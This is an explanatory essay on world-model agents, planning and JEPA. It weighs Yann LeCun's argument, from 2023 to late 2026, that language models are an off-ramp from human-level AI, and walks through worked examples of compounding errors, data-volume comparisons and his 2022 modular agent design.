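# World-model agents and the claim that language models are an off-ramp to advanced AI

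## World models, language models and agents that plan

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, can use a world model to estimate the results of several actions and take the one that looks best. Language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, come from a different line of research, in which developers train networks mainly to predict text. Researchers disagree about which approach leads to human-level AI, and investors have put large sums into both.

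In *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*, a Twitter thread of 4 February 2023, Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed that language models lead away from human-level AI because they only react, one word at a time, and can neither plan nor reason. But he also wrote, according to the bookmarking site upcarta's copy of the thread, that the kind of network used in language models would be one component of a system that does plan and that learns models of reality.

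### How a language model learns, and how it acts

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. To make a language model, developers give such a network long stretches of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, p(next token | all tokens so far). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

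Pre-training produces a network that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. In one version, people judge the answers, and the reward follows their preferences. Another version uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, automatic checking accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what the models know still comes from pre-training. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

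Developers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory file and a command line. A user states a goal in words. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts what comes next from the longer text. This repeats until the model writes that the task is done. The agent often writes a plan and revises it after a failure. But the plan is also predicted text, and in the usual design no separate component forecasts what each step will do before the agent takes it.

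### Comparing actions before taking one

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) survey 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and define a world model as a mapping T: S × A → Π(S), where S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Π(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The model takes the present state and a proposed action and returns a probability for each possible next state.

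Suppose a woman carries a tray with a full glass to a closed door. She can push the door with her shoulder, which takes one second but which she estimates has an even chance of spilling the drink. Or she can set the tray on a table, open the door and pick the tray up again, which takes five seconds and spills nothing. To choose, she needs a cost function, a rule that assigns each state or plan a number she tries to minimize. Suppose hers assigns 10 to a spill and 1 to each second. Before acting, she calculates an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for pushing the door and 5 for using the table, so she uses the table.

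If the glass is empty, a spill has a cost of 0 and the push has a cost of 1, so she pushes. Her forecasts about doors and trays are the same, and only the costs have changed. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) treats this separation of forecasts from costs as a main reason for building world models. An agent that has learned how its surroundings behave can take up a new goal without relearning them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning ties behaviour to one reward and has to start over when the reward changes.

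The forecast is the weak point, since a search for the lowest cost will also find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. If the woman's model had wrongly rated the push with a full glass as safe, the search would have chosen it, at a cost of 1. Researchers call this model exploitation. It gets worse over long plans because each forecast builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

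A robot has a further difficulty because it sees the door only through a camera, and even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. Many world models therefore include an encoder, a network that compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers called a representation. The representation should keep the details that matter for the forecast, such as the tilt of the tray, and drop irrelevant ones, such as the grain of the wood.

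Oh describes the forecasting loop. The encoder turns the current observation into a representation, and the agent proposes an action. The model updates its memory of what has happened so far, which helps it keep track of things out of view, and predicts the next representation. The agent proposes a second action from that prediction, and the loop repeats for as many steps as the agent looks ahead. Oh calls the imagined sequence a rollout. Another network, the decoder, can turn each predicted representation back into an image, but an agent that only has to choose actions may not need one. Developers train the system on recordings of what followed each action, adjusting the weights until the forecasts match them.

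### Planning on the spot or practising beforehand

An agent can use its rollouts when choosing how to act, by searching for the sequence of actions a₁, …, a_H that minimizes the total cost of the predicted states, c(ŝ₁) + … + c(ŝ_H), where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. LeCun has this use in mind. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that a model that predicts the world after an action is what makes planning possible. The search can require a lot of computation. Three options at each of ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans, so practical planners examine only a promising fraction of them. Many also take only the first action of the best plan, observe the result and plan again, which engineers call model-predictive control.

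Alternatively, the agent can work through many rollouts before it has to act and store what it learns in a policy, a rule (usually another neural network) that maps each state to an action. The woman with the tray would have imagined going through the door a thousand times the night before, and would now act without comparing her options.

Specialists call the first approach decision-time planning and the second background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as an example of decision-time planning. It describes the appeal as quick adaptation, since an agent with an accurate model can improve its behaviour as soon as it searches. However, the agent has to do this computation at every move, while a trained policy produces an action almost at once. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs.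 Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared the two approaches on tasks that need fast responses. Background planning did better when they compared classical versions of the approaches, but in modern versions decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent had to learn its model while acting and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a changed task. The study offers hypotheses as well as theoretical results, so it does not settle which approach a builder should prefer.

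"Planning" also has looser meanings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition under which an agent can plan without an explicit world model, but notes that reinforcement-learning researchers usually require one. The stricter meaning applies to LeCun's proposal, where planning means choosing actions by searching over the results that a world model predicts.

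### What JEPA, Dreamer and the simulators predict

LeCun favours a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of missing or future data instead of the data itself. Because the network isn't trained to produce a picture of the future, it can ignore details that nobody could forecast, such as the exact ripples in a glass of water. A JEPA only makes predictions, so to make it part of an agent, engineers add a cost function and a planner. When the agent has to act, the planner searches for the actions whose predicted representations best meet the objective. One drawback, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that the prediction is a list of numbers, not an image a person can inspect.

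Dreamer-style agents forecast in representations too, but their training includes a decoder that must rebuild the original observation, which ties the representation to what the agent saw. The model also predicts the reward and whether the task will continue, so the agent can score a rollout entirely inside its own model. It uses the scores to train a policy that picks its actions. After training, a Dreamer agent does not search before it acts.

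A generative world simulator predicts what a camera would see, producing video or a scene that responds to a user's or an agent's actions. Google's Genie 3, for example, turns a text prompt into an environment that a program can move through. A person or a separate agent chooses the actions, not the simulator, and developers can train that agent's policy in the generated scene.

Most recent research has gone into generating images and video. Of the 163 papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues that built a system, 100 belong to the two groups that mainly generate pixels or tokens, 29 to the group that includes Dreamer, and only 5 to JEPA. The survey somewhat understates JEPA work because it leaves out papers on learning representations without actions. The approaches are also starting to overlap. Some researchers have trained game-playing agents inside a video generator, much as Dreamer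 trains inside its own forecasts. Others have combined video prediction with a vision-language-action model, a robot controller built by extending a language model to take images and output actions. If that kind of hybrid turned out to be the successful design, it would be hard to say whether language models had been an off-ramp or a step toward advanced AI.

### The picture inside a language model

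"World model" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion in this debate. A language model may form an internal representation of the things its text describes, because doing so helps it predict the text. Oh calls this an implicit world model and illustrates it with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. When asked what will happen in the next second, a model trained on both text and images answers that the diver will finish rotating and enter the water hands first with a splash. This knowledge is spread through the network's representations, and there is no separate forecasting function for a planner to call.

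The quality of such pictures is uncertain. Transformer describes two experiments with differing results. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, researchers trained networks to give turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The directions were almost flawless, but the map the researchers recovered from inside the networks was full of nonsensical routes and physical impossibilities. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a sound internal map, and an agent that relied on a faulty one after a road closure could make serious mistakes.

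Here, "world model" without a qualifier means an explicit one, a component that takes a state and an action and returns a forecast. LeCun claims that human-level AI needs such a component. Evidence that language models implicitly represent the world weakens his claim only if they can also use that representation to make the same kind of forecast.

### Why the technical route matters to a scenario

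A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. Governments write several at a time and test their plans against each, so a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026 as a set of scenarios for stress-testing policy, and explicitly not as predictions. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, describes four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress.

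They start from recent trends, which come largely from language models and their relatives. The computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If progress came to depend on world models instead, that trend would be a poorer guide to when advances will arrive, because an input other than computation might run short. World models need video, ideally first-person recordings of ordinary tasks, which Transformer describes as much harder to obtain than text. Startups already pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A company with many robots or a large stock of such video could then matter more than it does in a scenario about text and chips.

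The route to advanced AI also affects which safety assumptions are reasonable in a scenario. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text, which makes them easier to steer than systems that learn entirely from their own experience. An agent that learned from video and its own trials would have less of this advantage.

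## LeCun's claim that language models are an off-ramp, and the record since 2023

LeCun has been making the off-ramp claim for almost four years. His conclusion has hardly changed since the thread that upcarta dates to 4 February 2023, but the systems he is talking about have changed a great deal, and so have some of his reasons.

### The claim from 2023 to late 2026

LeCun (2024) set out the case at length in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard. He called language models "doomed" and wrote that they cannot approach human-level intelligence. He accepted that they were good for drafting and polishing text and for helping programmers write code, but listed things they were not good for, including factual and consistent answers, reasoning, planning, mathematics, and using tools such as search engines and calculators.

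LeCun's criticism had not softened by early 2026. In a New York Times interview quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), he said that current systems "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. In April he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But at Brown he stressed that these systems are helpless in the physical world, and that has been his main theme since.

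In July he told the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, that language models can pass the bar exam and write code. He called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, such as video or readings from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes his position at the event as that they handle sequences of symbols well. In October, in Seoul, he counted mathematics among their strengths, according to a Korea Herald account relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He explained that coding and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

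So LeCun moved mathematics from his list of language models' weaknesses to his list of their strengths in about two and a half years. He went further at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), allowing that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". Only the words in quotation marks are his own, so this is thin evidence that he has changed his mind.

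LeCun's claim has narrowed towards continuous, noisy data, but the technical argument behind the narrower version is old. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the technologist James Manyika, explains the argument. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can give every possible next token a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Some developers cut images into small squares and treat each square like a word. LeCun says this does not work very well because most of the detail in the next frame is not in the frames before it.

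If he is right about this, predicting raw video is a poor way to learn about the physical world, but a language model might still be able to do intellectual work. LeCun uses "human-level AI" for systems with all the capabilities of humans, so a system that could do most research and office work but could not clear a table would not qualify. Such a system would still transform the economy, and a government that had planned around the off-ramp claim would be unprepared for it.

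### Errors that accumulate

The Harvard slides include a short formula that LeCun used to argue that the problem is built into the design. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let n be the number of tokens. If errors are independent and the model can never undo one, then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is free of errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun wrote that nobody can fix this without a major redesign. In the New York Times interview of January 2026, he was still arguing that mistakes accumulate as tasks become more complex.

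The argument depends mainly on the assumption that no error can be undone. People who write programs or proofs make mistakes all the time and catch most of them. Suppose a model errs on 1% of tokens but later notices and fixes 99% of its errors. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds about 90% of the time. The decline is still exponential, and at 10,000 tokens the success rate falls to 37%. Correction makes the workable length a hundred times greater but does not remove the limit. Success on longer tasks therefore depends on whether developers can reduce uncorrected errors as fast as tasks get longer, which the formula does not predict.

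It also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong. Many tokens are almost impossible to get wrong, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket. If only 10 of the 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, and the model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, the answer is right about 90% of the time even if the model never corrects a mistake.

An outside check helps even more. If each attempt at a problem has a 37% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts give about a 99% chance of finding one.

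Mathematics now provides a very large example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, and two Lean community organizations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified it a day later. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of an uncorrected error, the whole proof would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. Lean makes a proof of this length manageable by rejecting faulty steps.

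A world model's errors also accumulate, so LeCun's own design has the same problem. His remedy is model-predictive control, in which the agent plans again after every action. A coding agent corrects itself in much the same way when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again, so compounding error does not distinguish the two designs. The consequences of a mistake distinguish them better. A coding agent can usually undo a bad edit, but a robot cannot undo dropping a glass, so it has more reason to predict the result before acting.

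### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun also argues from the volume of data. On the Harvard slides, he compared the text used to train a language model with the data that reaches a child's brain through the eyes in four years, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more. He made the comparison again in an interview that circulated in November 2026, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* summarises. The table shows both versions, calculated from his inputs. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

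| | Slides, March 2024 | Interview, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 60 to 90 TB |
| Child's waking hours in four years | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes per second from the eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Total for the child | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's total divided by text | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

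LeCun rounds both 2026 totals to 100 TB and calls them equal. The child's lead has therefore almost disappeared, but only partly because training text grew. The text total rose by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and the remaining factor of 10 comes from a lower estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry. Because revising one estimate can change the result tenfold, the comparison gives the argument little support.

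Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. At the lower rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for one minute takes in 120 million bytes, about as many as 400 novels of 100,000 tokens each, but the novels contain far more about the world. In the comparison's defence, repetition is useful, because a child has to see many cups fall before she can expect the next one to. But that argument is about the kind of experience children have, which a byte count does not measure.

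Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument. They learn to speak, reason and plan without any of this visual data, so human-level intelligence does not require taking in a hundred terabytes through the eyes. But because these children can hear, touch and move things, they are not evidence that text alone is enough.

LeCun concludes from the November figures that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. This claim is weaker than the one he made in 2023, and many developers of language models could accept it, since they already train on images as well as text. To rule out their approach, he has to rely on his separate argument that predicting video piece by piece does not work.

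### Fixed computation and reasoning models

A language model does the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. In an interview at IIT Madras, published as Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), LeCun contrasted this with reasoning, which can take more steps for a harder problem. He described reasoning as a search through possible answers, like looking for the shortest route on a map or exploring moves in chess.

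This is true of a single token. But a model that writes a chain of thought runs its whole network again for each token, and each run can draw on everything written so far, so the limit on each token no longer limits the computation used for the whole answer. If one run takes c steps of computation, a model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before it answers has used 5,000c steps. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, which teaches the model to write more when a problem needs it.

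LeCun's response depends partly on how he defines a language model. In the conversation with Manyika he says that a pure language model does no search. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate sequences and have a second network pick the best, but describes these as "no longer pure LLMs". That is a fair description, but it leaves the off-ramp claim with two possible meanings. If "language model" means a bare network with no further training, tools or search, the claim may well be true, but the leading companies no longer rely on such a network. If it means the systems those companies sell, the fixed-computation argument is now much weaker.

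LeCun has a better argument, which still holds. A system that searches through candidate answers needs a way to tell which are good. In the same conversation, LeCun points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, but that more often a human has to judge the output. This fits the recent progress on automatically checked tasks that Transformer describes. No tool can check a plan to reorganise a warehouse the way Lean checks a proof. LeCun wants to use a world model to forecast what the plan would lead to, but that brings back the danger of model exploitation.

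LeCun also criticizes how language models are trained. Developers pay experts to write example answers, but people can ask an unlimited number of questions, and a system that looked brilliant can look stupid when someone words a question in an unfamiliar way. He thinks a language model has to be trained for every situation it may encounter. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with this view, because there was no known proof to train on.

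Claude worked with Alpöge, though. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles an analogous question in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how many were needed. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he acknowledges that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

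One spectacular success is also weak evidence of how often a system fails at ordinary work. LeCun's complaint still holds on the narrower point of reliability in long tasks with many steps. Transformer judged in July 2026 that leading language models were getting better at breaking large goals into steps but were often unreliable on such tasks.

### Grounding, and the Othello and street-map studies

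LeCun holds that most human and animal knowledge is not verbal, so a system trained on text can be fluent without knowing how the world works. Critics reply that a network can predict text well only if it builds some model of what the text describes. They often cite the Othello experiment of 2022 as evidence.

Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position, which a list of past moves does not include. According to Transformer, the network represented the board internally and used that representation to play. The second finding is important because a pattern that researchers can detect inside a network but that doesn't affect its output would not be much of a world model.

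Othello is also about as easy a test as one could design, because a complete list of moves determines the position exactly. Networks trained on driving directions in New York, a messier setting, gave almost flawless directions but had learned a faulty map. This is possible because many different maps give the same next turn on an ordinary trip and differ only on unusual ones. It is therefore risky to infer understanding from test results.

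Neither experiment settles the matter for today's leading models. Both teams trained networks on a single kind of sequence, whereas a commercial model learns from books, code, maps and photographs that describe the same things in different ways. That variety might correct errors in a model's internal map, or it might only make them harder to find.

The experiments also don't test the ability LeCun cares about most, which is forecasting the result of an action. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of what they do. Taken literally, this is too strong. A language model can predict that a drink may spill if someone carrying a full glass on a tray pushes a door open with her shoulder. But that forecast leaves out details such as the angle of the tray and the weight of the door, so it is far too coarse for a robot arm that has to move by the right number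 of centimetres. An agent deciding which email to send may have nothing to forecast beyond what words can describe.

### LeCun's dated predictions

Few of LeCun's predictions have come due. In April 2025 he told Newsweek that language models would be largely obsolete within five years, according to the copy of the article in chatainews' *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025). The deadline for that prediction is April 2030. He added that if his team could make its approach work within three to five years, there would be a much better paradigm for systems that reason and plan.

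The first nineteen months have gone against LeCun, as language models took on harder work and world models did not displace them. In July 2026 Transformer judged that general-purpose world models would not replace language models for everyday use in the short term. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, compared current world models to GPT-2, an early and much smaller OpenAI language model. But three years is a long time in this field, and if the best systems in 2030 combine both approaches, it will be hard to judge whether language models have become "obsolete".

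LeCun's forecasts for his own approach are cautious. In October 2024 he told Shaastra that if current theories worked out, researchers would know in six or seven years whether they were on a good path to animal-level intelligence, and that human-level intelligence might follow "within the decade" with some luck. Eighteen months later, at Brown, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. The two statements are compatible if "within the decade" meant within ten years, but if it meant by 2030, he has moved his date back.

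For these forecasts to hold, language models would have to become obsolete by 2030, when their replacement would, by LeCun's own estimate, still be well short of human level. That could happen if world models became cheaper or more reliable at the work people now give to language models. But the main advantage of world models is in robots and factories, so one would not expect them to make language models obsolete.

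At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun made a shorter-range prediction that will be easier to judge. He said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". "Country of geniuses" is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for very capable AI working at large scale. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* reports that LeCun told CNBC the same month that he did not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems" until developers base them on world models. That prediction has no date, and people could disagree about what counts as "generalized", "reliable" or "agentic".

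His statements about what language models cannot do have held up less well. In March 2024 he listed mathematics and tool use among the things they were not good for. Agents now work mainly through tools, and he himself praises the models' mathematics. The list was a reasonable description of the models of early 2024, but he also wrote that language models could not approach human-level intelligence and that fixing their compounding errors would require a major redesign. Developers kept the basic design, a network that produces one token after another, and changed the training and the software around it. Unless that counts as a major redesign, he underestimated what the approach could do.

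### Driving, housework and learning from little

Two days after Alpöge announced his proof, LeCun replied to Elon Musk, who had said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces LeCun's post. He wrote that there was still no level-5 self-driving car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. He argued that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of recorded driving. He also wrote that no robot came close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

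People learn to drive with far less practice than driverless cars need. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads, and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. The article's writer qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, or less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's road mileage. One person who replied to LeCun objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is correct, and it is part of LeCun's argument. He believes that those years give a teenager a model of how objects move and people behave, which is why 20 hours of practice are enough.

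Another reply was that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. This is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot drive, but it doesn't explain why they need so much practice.

Driving is weak evidence against language models in particular, though, because Waymo's driving system is not a language model. It learns from experience on real and simulated roads, which is closer to what LeCun recommends. Its need for so much data counts against current learning methods in general, and LeCun's own approach has not yet been shown to learn driving from less. The example also weakens his argument from data volume. Machines lack the ability to learn a lot from a little data. If volume were the main shortage, self-driving cars would have surpassed teenage drivers long ago, since a billion hours of driving is 62,500 times the 16,000 hours that a child is awake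 in four years.

Language models have a similar weakness. If a user puts three examples of a new format into a prompt, the model will usually follow them. But its weights stay fixed once training ends, so it does not build on the experience the way a learner driver does between lessons. LeCun's standard example for housework is a ten-year-old who can clear a table and fill a dishwasher after minutes of learning. No robot matches this, whether it was built from a language model or a world model.

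Some leaders of companies that build language models share a weaker form of LeCun's view. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer, which leaves an equal chance that existing techniques will be enough with some innovation. He does not say that one of the missing ideas must be a world model.

### Results that would refute the claim

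A controller that was mainly a text predictor, with no separate component for forecasting the results of actions, would refute the claim if it could make a robot do a day's housework in homes the robot had never seen, or if it learned to drive an unfamiliar vehicle in tens of hours. LeCun's CNBC prediction would be refuted sooner, by an agent without such a component that reliably handled long office tasks where no program can check the work and mistakes have serious consequences.

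Language models proving more theorems will not refute LeCun's claim, because he has already conceded that they can do mathematics and write code. Another year without a household robot does not confirm it either, since clumsy robot hands, expensive hardware or a shortage of recordings from robots would cause the same delay even if a language model could run the robot well.

Hybrid systems will cause the most argument. Suppose a vision-language-action model with an added video predictor learns to clear tables. LeCun could say that the video predictor is the world model he had been asking for, and a language-model company could say that its product had simply learned to see. Engineers could settle part of the dispute by switching off the video predictor and measuring how much worse the robot clears tables.

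## LeCun's 2022 design for an agent that plans with a world model

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), published five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, describes the kind of agent LeCun would build instead of a language model. It is a position paper with no experiments. LeCun writes that other researchers had already proposed almost all of its ideas, and that he was proposing a way to assemble them. He also lists the parts he did not yet know how to build, so readers can check how far the work has come since.

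### The modules and what passes between them

A household robot of this design might have to move a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room. Its perception module, an encoder, turns camera images into a representation of the current state, s₀. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as reaching, gripping and rolling forward. The world model uses s₀ and the proposed actions to predict the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls its energy, and the actor revises its proposal to lower the total. When it can't find a sequence with lower total energy, it sends the first action to the motors.

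The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost by hand, and training never changes it. In a robot it might rise when the battery runs low, a motor overheats or the gripper meets too much force, and LeCun compares it to pain and hunger. The trainable critic is a network that estimates how high the intrinsic cost will be later. Without a critic, a robot that plans ten seconds ahead would not take into account that a trip to the far end of the garden will leave it stranded in an hour. The total cost is a weighted sum of k intrinsic terms (IC) and l critic terms (TC):

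C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_lTC_l(s)

The critic learns from the short-term memory, which stores the time, state and intrinsic cost at each moment. In training, the critic retrieves an old state s_τ and the intrinsic cost that followed some time δ later. An algorithm then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction from s_τ, (IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ))². After the battery has gone flat a few times, the critic predicts a high cost for the garden while the battery is still half full.

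The memory also stores the current state of the world. Moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room changes only the bottle and the two rooms. LeCun therefore suggests a memory with separate entries for separate things, so the world model can update three entries instead of predicting the state of the whole house again.

Finally, the configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It might change the weights u and v in the cost and set the perception module to look for bottles. (Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules because it counts the two costs as one.) LeCun assumes that the agent has a single world model, which the configurator adapts to each task, so the agent can work on only one complex task at a time.

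LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that learning cannot change it and cause the agent to drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator controls the weights on the cost's terms, and setting a weight to zero has the same effect as deleting the term. He acknowledges that complex adjustments of this kind could make the agent's basic drives, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control.

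### Reacting and planning

LeCun gives the agent two ways to act, which he compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode 1 a policy network turns the state directly into an action, a₀ = A(s₀), without using the world model or the costs. In Mode 2 the actor solves a planning problem:

choose a₀, …, a_T₋₁ to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where s_t₊₁ = Pred(s_t, a_t)

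Pred is the world model. Planning with it is model-predictive control, which engineers have used for decades, except that the agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

A small case shows how it works. An agent stands at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 3. It has two moves, each of which can be −1, 0, 1 or 2, and its world model simply adds the move to the position. The cost is the squared distance from the target at the end, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared moves:

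(s₂ − 3)² + 0.1(a₀² + a₁²)

The second part is a penalty for effort, which a real agent could measure as a drop in its battery level. The table shows five of the 16 possible plans.

| Moves | Positions reached | Distance cost | Effort cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, then 1 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2, then 2 | 2, 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
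| 0, then 0 | 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9.0 |

The plans (1, 2) and (2, 1) tie for the lowest cost, 0.5, and every other plan has a cost of at least 1.2. If the agent tries to move by 1 but slips and ends up at 2, it plans again from there and finds that one more step of 1 is enough, at a cost of 0.1.

Now suppose there is a hole in the floor at position 2, and the designer forbids any plan that lands there. That rules out (2, 1) and leaves (1, 2) as the only best plan, with no retraining. The second move of (1, 2) passes over the hole, which is fine for an agent that jumps, but one that rolls along the floor would fall in. The rule doesn't prevent this because it checks only where each move ends, and a constraint on predicted states can't catch dangers that the predictions leave out.

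The toy agent counts distance only at the end, whereas LeCun's formula adds up the cost of every predicted state. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulated task where an agent must get from one room to another around a randomly placed wall. Adding up the distance at every step did 8% better than counting only the last state. With the sum, the best agent reached its goal in 97% of attempts.

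The toy agent can easily check all 16 of its plans, but a robot arm can move each joint by any amount, so it has too many plans to check. LeCun therefore requires every module to be differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. If the toy agent could make moves of any size and started from the plan (0, 0), a small increase in either move would reduce the cost by about six times the increase. Repeated small adjustments would lead to two moves of about 1.43 each, with a cost of 0.43. This method can fail where the cost jumps, as it does at the edge of the hole, and LeCun accepts that the actor would then need another kind of search.

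Planning in Mode 2 takes a lot of computation, so LeCun wants the agent to learn to take the same actions without planning each time. After planning for a while, the agent trains its policy network to reproduce the actions it chose, much as a learner driver eventually stops having to think about every gear change. The policy network can also draft a plan for Mode 2 to improve.

### How a JEPA learns to predict

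LeCun expected designing and training the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. He proposed JEPA to overcome it. In his example, a car approaches a fork in the road, where x is a short video of the car before the fork and y is a video of the same car a few seconds later.

One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, which might contain the car's position, direction and speed. Another encoder turns y into s_y. A predictor takes s_x and tries to produce s_y. But the first video does not show which way the driver will turn, so the predictor also receives a latent variable, z, which stands for whatever x does not reveal. Here z needs only two values, left and right. The error is

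E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between two representations, for example as the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose the representation includes the car's sideways position, and the predictor returns −1 for a left turn and +1 for a right turn. If the car ends up at 0.9, the squared errors are 3.61 for left and 0.01 for right. The system keeps the value of z for a right turn because its error is lower, and training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to reduce the remaining 0.01. Without z, the predictor would have to give the same answer for both branches. If half the cars turn each way, the answer with the lowest average squared error is 0, which is on the grass between the two roads.

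A network that predicts pixels has this problem across the whole image. LeCun notes that early video predictors without latent variables produced blurry pictures, because the average of many possible futures is a blur. Predicting pixels also wastes effort. If a distant car covers 650 pixels of a 256-by-256 image and the trees beside the road cover 26,000, an error measured pixel by pixel gives the trees 40 times the weight of the car. A JEPA's encoder can omit the unpredictable leaves from s_y.

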